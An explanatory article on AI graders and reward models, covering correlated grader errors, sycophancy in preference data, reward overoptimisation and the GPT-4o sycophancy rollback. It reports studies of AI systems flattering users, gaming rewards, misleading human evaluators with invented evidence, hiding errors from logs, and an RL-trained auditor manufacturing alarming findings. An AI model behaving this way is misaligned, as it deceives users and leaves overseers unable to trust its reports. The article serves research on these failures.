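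Posner acknowledges that a detailed rubric leaves less room for rewarding a creative answer. Such a rubric could therefore increase agreement with the professor while worsening the grading of the most original students. The study also suggests using the model to find exams where its grade differs sharply from the professor's, so that the professor can reread them. This more modest use of the model works even if nobody knows in advance which grade is wrong.

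### Why more graders add little

A developer might hope to remove a grader's mistakes by asking several graders and taking a majority vote. Suppose each grader is wrong in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, voting works very well. But suppose that in 15% of cases every grader makes the same mistake, and only the remaining mistakes are independent:

| Share of wrong verdicts | One grader | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
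|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 10.4% | Almost 0% |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 20% | 15.8% | 15% |

Real graders are closer to the second row. Mikhailov and colleagues studied the five graders that best predicted people's choices, each from a different company. When one was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong about it 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and disagreed with the human annotator. If each had been wrong 38% of the time independently, this would have happened in only 0.8%. A majority vote of the five matched people's choices 68.2% of the time, slightly less than the best single grader's 68.8%.

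Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' rather than the graders'. One person labelled each comparison, and another person only reviewed the label. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the graders picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, which could easily be a difference of opinion.

Rao and Callison-Burch found similar overlap between different kinds of grader. In 84 cases that Jev had got wrong with high confidence, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed with one another about most of these cases, so here too some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

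Sun and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly, and voting didn't help much either. A vote of the three best graders was right only about one percentage point more often than the best grader alone. Yet in 99% of cases at least one grader in the whole pool gave the correct verdict, so the difficulty is knowing which grader to trust in a given case.

Reading the graders' explanations doesn't solve this, because an explanation can clearly support a wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people graders' explanations for verdicts that disagreed with the human label. The readers could work out the grader's verdict from 87% of these explanations, and only 2% pointed to the human annotator's verdict.

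Combining graders helps more when they measure different things. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten graders, each with its own rubric, such as truthfulness or conciseness. The average of their scores explained 50% of the variation in overall ratings, compared with 35% for the best single grader. But those ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student or a chief executive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the average would predict real people's ratings, or which answers are correct, better than the best single grader would.

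### How many correct labels can a grader save?

Even a fairly accurate grader can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a grader answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers serve as the answer key. One model gets those 80 right and five more, while a better model gets the same 80 and 15 more. The weaker model scores 95 because it shares 15 of the grader's 20 mistakes, and the better model scores 85 because it shares only five. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the order always reverses in this way when every model is right wherever the grader is right.

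A grader with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. If its verdicts are correct 85% of the time for every model, that accuracy alone guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. To guarantee the order of models two points apart, its verdicts would have to be correct more than 99% of the time.

The usual remedy is to collect some correct verdicts and use them to measure the grader's bias. The grader judges a very large number of a model's answers, which costs little, and people establish the correct verdict for a small random sample. The developer then calculates:

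estimate = grader's average verdict on the large set + average of (correct verdict − grader's verdict) on the small sample

Each verdict is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term cancels the grader's bias on average, but it has to be measured again for each model. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a correction that works for one model may not work equally well for another.

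The precision of the estimate depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. If the developer gives the grader's verdicts the best possible weight, using them improves the estimate as much as enlarging the small sample by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it treats the grader as a black box and draws its sample at random.

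If a grader is right about the answers at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right about the questions, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two. The developer then needs at least half as many correct labels as without the grader, however many answers the grader judges.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 questions right, and the grader misjudges 10 of every 100 answers. If the grader accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five of the 90 right ones, *ρ*² is about 0.20, and the developer needs about 800 correct labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give without a grader. If the grader rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, *ρ*² is 0.44 and about 560 labels are enough. The saving is limited because the grader makes mistakes as often as the model does, so measuring the grader's error rate takes almost as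 many labels as measuring the model's.

The limit of one half doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as it may be when the grader has a reference solution, or when a strong grader judges a weaker model. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, for instance, the limit on the factor rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues checked the savings on multiple-choice exam questions and on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons. With yes/no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the exam questions, it was often well below two.

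## Do reward models learn quality or what raters like?

Developers can also train a dedicated grader, called a reward model, on raters' choices between pairs of answers. Anything it learns about quality must come from those choices or from the language model it is based on.

### How choices become scores

The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. When a rater compares answers A and B, developers assume that the chance of the rater picking A depends only on how far apart the scores are:

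probability of choosing A = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*t*))

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, uses the difference between two answers' scores to calculate the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. A score means nothing on its own, since adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

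Developers then look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. In practice, a computer adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = ln(1 + e^(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead and large when it is far behind.

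Suppose 100 people compare the two replies to the tax deadline question. Seventy pick the warm reply with the wrong date and 30 pick the curt reply with the right one. If the warm reply's score is higher by *d*, the probability of these choices is σ(*d*)^70 × (1 − σ(*d*))^30. This is highest when σ(*d*) = 0.7, so *d* = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, and the wrong reply gets the higher score. The true deadline isn't part of the calculation, so being right helps the curt reply only if it leads more raters to pick it.

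Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a user states a false belief and some possible answers agree with him while others correct him. For every pair with one answer of each kind, they take the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, which is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) if a share *p* choose it. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds is how much higher the agreeing answers score on average. If the formula is only roughly right, the agreeing answers still score higher on average as long as the raters' bias toward them is large compared with the formula's error.

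Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is superb. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

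### Do raters reward agreeing with the user?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such a bias in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

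Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a language model wrote 4,096 persuasive replies endorsing it, and the researchers used an Anthropic reward model to pick the best. A different reward model, the one for Anthropic's Claude 2, scored these replies above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison was hardly fair, because the replies had been selected from thousands and the correction gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

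However, users are often right, and then a good reply should agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated sound user claims from unsound ones in three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether the user's claim was sound and how strongly each reply supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more supportive reply minus how often they preferred the less supportive one.

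| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (website users) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Sound claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unsound moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two replies were equally supportive. Leaving those out, the preferred reply was the more supportive one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. So raters' liking for agreement is fairly weak, and some of it is a liking for replies that agree with people who are right. Chatbot Arena's users are the worrying exception, since they favoured support for unsound moral claims more than support for sound factual ones. (Here a language model decided which moral claims were unsound, and some users would dispute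 its decisions.)

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from harmless choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many sound claims from users may learn to reward agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, reward models trained on people's ratings of replies to their own questions should be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings of replies to strangers' questions. They leave this as a conjecture. The Chatbot Arena figures fit it, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

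Raters aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to continue text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor. They mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user objected, but every version with further training abandoned its answer more often.

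### Confidence and length

Raters also find it hard to spot errors in a confident answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. When they checked a sample themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with a separate group's ratings of overall quality, though good answers may sound more assertive.

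Another test compared ratings of overall quality with other people's reports of specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request, which a rater can see immediately, lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors, which a rater has to check for, lowered it much less.

The crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer also affected how they rated its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although the question doesn't affect whether the answer's statements are true.

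Length is harder to assess because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that the rise flattens out after about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). Reward models therefore score longer answers higher partly because those answers contain more information.

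### What current reward models score highly

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on questions with known answers. To test for length bias, it used school maths problems and compared a wrong solution of about 180 words with a correct one that was either similarly short or about 480 words long. DeBERTa's scores did not distinguish correct from wrong solutions when both were short, but it usually scored the correct one higher when it was long. Several of the newer models scored the correct solution lower when it was long, sometimes below the wrong one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

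All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, although a wrong answer does less harm if it is marked as uncertain.

The sycophancy test took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal model would show 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second.

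| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Chose the correct answer when the user suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues measured this differently and found a problem of similar size. They took questions in which the user had stated or defended a wrong answer. For each one, they had a language model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting him. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

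Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' length and confidence biases by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with each and subtracting it. The same method failed for sycophancy because it also made the models less likely to choose the correct answer when the user had suggested it. This could be because users in the training data were often right, so agreeing with them usually meant being correct.

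Replacing the human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, an open Google model that was given Anthropic's written principles for Claude as a guide. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

### One score for people who disagree

How much raters agree depends on what they are judging. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement, corrected for chance, at 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. Developers often check raters by how well they agree with others, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that these checks don't remove a bias shared by raters who work under the same conditions.

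A single score handles real differences of taste badly. If raters chose a short reply over a thorough one 70% of the time, the short reply would score 0.85 higher, whether each rater chose it 70% of the time or 70% of raters always chose it and 30% never did. In the second case, the ranking would be wrong for the 30% who always prefer the thorough reply.

If raters also compare a medium-length reply with the short and thorough ones, and 70% of them always prefer the shorter reply while 30% always prefer the longer one, every comparison splits 70 to 30. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons. A 70% preference corresponds to a score lead of 0.85, and leads add up, so a lead of 0.85 for short over medium and another 0.85 for medium over thorough would predict that 84% choose the short reply over the thorough one. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict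 that 64% prefer the shorter of two replies next to each other in length, and 76% prefer the short reply to the thorough one.

In their experiment with 14 simulated characters as raters, Sprejer and colleagues combined ten graders' scores in a formula to predict the ratings. The formula explained about 58% of the variation when each rating came from a character chosen at random, and about 70% when they fitted it to the average of all 14. For single characters, it explained between 44% (the child) and 69% (the student). The average is easier to predict because the characters' differences cancel out, but a child may get little from an answer that suits the average of a child, a professor and a chief executive. When the researchers corrupted some of the ratings, random errors did less damage than systematic distortions, such as avoiding both ends of the scale.

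Developers could try to predict each rater separately. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose "neutral". Three people judged each pair, and individuals disagreed with the consensus on 20% of the harmlessness items and 23% of the helpfulness items. The researchers then gave language models one to eight of an annotator's earlier decisions, sometimes with a transcript of the annotator explaining them, and asked the models to predict that person's verdict on a new pair.

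Without any examples, the language models matched the person's choice 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for guessing. The recommended set-up, with eight examples and the explanations, raised these rates to 58% and 56%, respectively. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from someone else, by about three to four percentage points, so the models' predictions did reflect something specific to the individual.

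However, the predictions did not significantly beat a rule that always gives each person's most frequent answer, such as "neutral". They were 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and either difference could be due to chance. When a person disagreed with the consensus, the predictions were right 36% to 37% of the time. The study used language models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. The annotators were not asked to judge the same pairs again, so it is also unclear how predictable their answers were.

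### Where the scores do track quality

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing one. Someone who can't explain why a misconception is false may still recognise a good explanation, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually did. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred the language models' answers to the datasets' reference answers, so people's choices can guide a developer to better answers than its existing examples. A comparison also cancels out a rater's general harshness or generosity, which Cortes and Lawrence had to subtract from conference reviewers' scores. But comparing answers doesn't help when a rater can't see the mistake, as with the tax deadline.

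*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests how well reward models recognise good answers. It has 1,865 requests, and in most parts the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, succeeded on 98% of requests that tested whether an answer was on topic, 97% on safety, 85% on facts, 78% on maths, and 66% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Programs checked whether answers followed those instructions, and people verified the maths. For facts, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, so mistakes they share may remain in the benchmark.

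Another part of the benchmark uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and doesn't put "red" far ahead of "green".

A high score on the benchmark doesn't rule out the biases above. Skywork-Llama-8B, which has the top score, followed 31% of the wrong suggestions in Fein and colleagues' test.

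Reward models with higher benchmark scores also tend to pick better answers on other tests, with a correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven such tests, and 113 reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. Six of the seven tests, including those of maths, coding and general knowledge, have answers that a program can check.

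The benchmark is a poorer guide to what happens when developers train a model on a reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues tried this with 17 reward models. The trained model's average on nine tests rose from 54.1 to above 60.3 in the best case, so preference scores can clearly help. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. Some of the highest scorers did much worse, because their developers had built them on a different language model from the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on an earlier benchmark, the original RewardBench, even went with worse results after training.

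Malik and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a reward model's ability to recognise a correct answer comes only partly from raters. They trained reward models from different language models and sets of preferences. On maths, the choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of preferences, and small reward models built on Qwen 2.5, which is good at maths, beat ones ten times their size built on Llama.

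This could let a reward model do better than its raters. If raters pick the true answer whenever they can recognise it, the reward model may learn to score true answers highly, and then use the language model's knowledge on questions the raters would get wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that raters do reward truthfulness to some extent. But raters also reward confidence and agreeing with the user, and the same training teaches the reward model to score those highly. Every reward model in Fein and colleagues' test picked the correct answer at first, but when the user suggested a wrong one, even the best model abandoned the correct answer about a quarter of the time.

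## What happens when a system is trained to win the predicted verdict?

Developers mostly use a reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers to a request and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods search for high scores, and a reward model that is right about most answers may still be wrong about the ones it scores highest.

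### Why a search finds the mistakes

Suppose 5% of a language model's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above any sound answer. The reward model ranks all other pairs of answers correctly. On random pairs, it is wrong only when exactly one of the two answers has the flaw, which happens 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Its accuracy in an ordinary test would be 90.5%.

Now a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 50 answers. A sound answer can win only if none of the 50 has the flaw, which happens about 8% of the time (0.95^50). The other 92% of the time, the reward model picks a flawed answer.

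| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Random scoring errors do much less harm. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, the highest-scoring of 50 answers then appears to be 3.2 standard deviations of quality better than a typical answer but is really 1.6 better, because half of its lead comes from luck. Picking from more answers still helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the share of the lead that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

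Systematic errors are more dangerous because a search can keep exploiting them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted a companion chatbot that sounded human, so in *Echo-N1* they trained a scorer to tell people's lines from a machine's. A scorer trained on lines without the surrounding conversation led to replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context.

Reinforcement learning can do more harm than selection because it changes what the language model writes. If flawed answers score well, they will grow beyond 5% of the model's answers. The model may also start writing kinds of answer that the raters never compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on raters' data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training can then push answers past the point where extra length helps.

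### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers need fresh verdicts at many stages of training to see when quality starts to fall, and human verdicts are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human evaluators. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score and also scored those answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

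They measured optimisation by how far the answers had moved from the starting model's. For any answer, one can work out how many times likelier the new model is to write it than the starting model was. The average logarithm of that ratio, over the new model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For best-of-*n* selection it depends only on *n*:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

So picking the best of 50 gives a KL of about 2.9, and the best of 1,000 about 5.9. Gao and colleagues use the square root of KL as the distance *d*. Counting the starting model's gold score as zero, they found that these formulas fit:

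best-of-*n* selection: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how fast the gold score rises early on and *β* how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and is back at zero at twice that distance. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, for example, the best choice would be to pick from about 150 answers, and someone would have to pick from about 24 million to lose the whole gain. The second curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

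Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In this experiment the penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping earlier.

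The gold model's verdicts count as correct by definition, so the curves reflect only the smaller models' errors in predicting them. With human raters, training can also exploit the raters' own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves this out. Training could exploit those mistakes even if the reward model predicted the raters perfectly.

### What later work adds

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods also overoptimise. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well when GPT-4's verdicts are used to measure quality, but a simple quadratic in *d* fits about equally well. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact formula.

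Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

*σ* · √(2 · min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *σ* is the spread of quality among answers, *K* is the KL allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that any given answer suits a new request. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. At best, a developer can find the best suitable answer among those, and the best of a growing number of random draws improves very slowly. If every answer suited every request, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise this limit by only 38%.

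Real reward models generalise to answers nobody compared, so the formula might have failed in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They advise letting the permitted KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising beyond that brings no benefit and risks making the answers worse.

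### Answers that convince without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes answers more correct or only more convincing, a question the gold-model experiments leave out.

Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained this model with two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest official tests as a stand-in for approval,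 because a pilot study had shown that people rely on a few simple tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
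| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The evaluators were just as careful after the training. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

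Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this set-up. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward models never received the passages, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

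They reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two versions. For the programs, they found a smaller fault: the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

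So the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence that when the reward can't detect whether an answer is correct, training can produce errors that fool real people, even those with the passage in front of them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less.

In a more recent example, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other AI models by questioning them and reporting worrying behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they still had to include models with nothing to find, because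 otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour because they see only part of what the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

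Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the installations fail. A success is worth 10 to the user, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user can't tell what to fix. An empty log could mean either that an error was hidden or that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides an error, she values it at −0.6.

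| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, she would have to believe, whenever she saw an empty log, that there was a more than 83% chance that the assistant had hidden errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result. Call an assistant's average value as it looks to the rater its apparent value. By definition,

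apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the assistant that looks best and the one that is best differ in both apparent and true value, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore make the rater overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", which includes hiding errors. They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification", because the assistant spends too much effort proving its worth. For example, it might print a long log that the user doesn't want, just to show that an installation succeeded.

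The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula given what they believe, and events that always look the same to the rater when they recur. It shows the direction of the errors but not their size. If developers knew exactly what raters would infer from each log, they could correct for it in training. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with this correction found it in three. Sometimes the raters' choices don't contain enough information for the correction to work. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so comparing logs can't show how the rater feels about the difference.

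### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also judge an answer wrongly because they like it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

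OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much the button signal contributed on its own.

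Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured the same thing that the new signal rewarded.

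OpenAI changed the model's system prompt and then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to take expert testers' impressions more seriously. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues' 2026 tests suggest that newer reward models are less sycophantic than older ones, though even the best still often followed a user's wrong suggestion. The tests covered only reward models, which score answers. A chatbot could be more or less sycophantic than these models, because developers combine several training signals and can train against sycophancy directly.

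### Does varied training favour seeking reward?

So far, training has taught models particular behaviours that score well, such as flattery. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from "reward-hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known program for a boat-racing game circled forever, hitting the same targets for points. It was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model may consider cheating on a programming test, decide that the grader would notice, and solve the problem properly. That model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, and it might cheat where it expects no one to check.

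Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why traits like this spread during reinforcement learning. The idea resembles natural selection. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its answers, and those answers score 0.8 on average while the rest score 0.6. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises to 13% after one round and 66% after ten, provided the average scores stay the same.

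*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a similar idea on a model learning school maths. It tracked patterns in the model's internal activity and froze the part of the network that produced them, so that only selection could change how common they were. Whether a pattern initially went with high or low rewards helped predict whether it would spread or decline, but the size and course of the change varied.

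The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. With a single kind of task, a model can practise until it does just as well without thinking about the grader, so reward-seeking loses its advantage. If the same amount of training covers a hundred kinds of task, the model gets much less practice at each, but thinking about what the grader wants may help with all of them. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a simpler model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

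The argument depends on reward-seeking earning higher scores and carrying over from one task to another. General skills such as careful reasoning also carry over, and varied training should favour them too. It is still uncertain whether current training produces reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked in the open model Olmo 3 for an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported, but didn't find it.

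## Does a capable learner report the truth or the evaluator's opinion?

A model can have information that its evaluators lack. If developers train it to answer questions using answers that people supply, it could learn to use all of its information or to predict what people would say. The results differ only where people would be wrong, which is where developers most need the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that guards a diamond.

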